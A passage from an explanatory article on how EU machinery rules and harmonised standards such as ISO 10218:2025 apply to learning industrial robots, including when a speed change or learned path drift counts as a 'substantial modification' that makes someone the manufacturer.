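The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) lists both parts of ISO 10218:2025 under the old directive, along with the 2024 edition of ISO 13855, the source of the assumed walking speed. The decision took effect on 7 September 2026 but repeals the whole list from 20 January 2027, when the directive ends, so the presumption of conformity lasts about four and a half months.

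A new list under the Machinery Regulation has to replace it, but none appears to have been published as of early December 2026. At the April meeting, the European Commission called its first decision on the list a priority and said a review of about 670 existing standards was nearly complete. It intends to carry over the vast majority, according to *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)*, a report from CECE, the construction equipment makers' trade body. If a standard doesn't cover a new requirement, such as those on AI, the Commission will list the standard with restrictions.

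ISO 10218:2025 seems likely to get such a restriction because it appears to contain no requirements specific to machine learning. An integrator could then rely on it for contact forces and stopping distances, but not for the rules on what a robot may learn. Until suitable standards exist under the Machinery Regulation, the omnibus gives high-risk systems a presumption of conformity for the AI part if they follow harmonised standards under the AI Act. Those standards are also late, which is one reason lawmakers give for postponing the AI Act's rules.

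Without a listed standard, the integrator of an ordinary cell has more documentation to write but can still assess the cell without a notified body, since robots aren't in Annex I. Under Part B, makers of safety scanners can do the same only if listed standards cover every relevant requirement. Certificates issued under the old directive remain valid until they expire, but the European Commission expects supplementary certificates where the new requirements on AI or cybersecurity apply.

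### When an update makes someone the manufacturer

Anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected part, including any assessment by a notified body. Only private individuals who modify a machine for their own use are exempt. The change can be physical or digital, and it must meet all of these conditions:

- It happens after someone has sold the machine or put it into service.
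- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- The new risk calls for guards or protective devices that require a change to the safety control system, or for extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

A robot that learns from pushes within enforced bounds does not undergo a substantial modification, because the integrator planned the learning and no update creates a new hazard. The same goes for a new version of a frozen planner that the supplier announced in advance. However, the manufacturer must include the planned changes in the original risk assessment. A supplier can't avoid the rule on substantial modification by writing in the manual that the robot's behaviour may change in any way.

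If the factory instead raises the arm's speed limit from 0.58 to 1.0 m/s to save time, a blow to a worker's chest would exceed the force limit. The cell would probably need a scanner connected to the safety controller to compensate. The factory would then have made a substantial modification and become the manufacturer.

Slow drift falls between these cases. Suppose the robot's path creeps towards a fixture where nobody set a limit, until a hand could be trapped there. The drift was unplanned and has created a new hazard, so the first three conditions hold. The fourth holds, and the drift counts as a substantial modification, if the factory has to install a new protective device, but not if it can simply reset the learned path. The hazard is the same in both cases, so the legal test is a poor guide to when a company should reassess a learning robot. CECE reports that the guide will cover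 substantial modification, but that chapter is not among the four the expert group has endorsed.

The definition is also written for modifications that a person carries out. When a robot has learned a hazardous path from hundreds of small pushes by workers on two shifts, that person is hard to identify. The workers didn't know they were modifying a machine, and it would be absurd to treat them as manufacturers. Their employer let the robot keep learning, and the integrator supplied a robot that could learn something hazardous, although section 1.2.1 required the integrator to prevent that.
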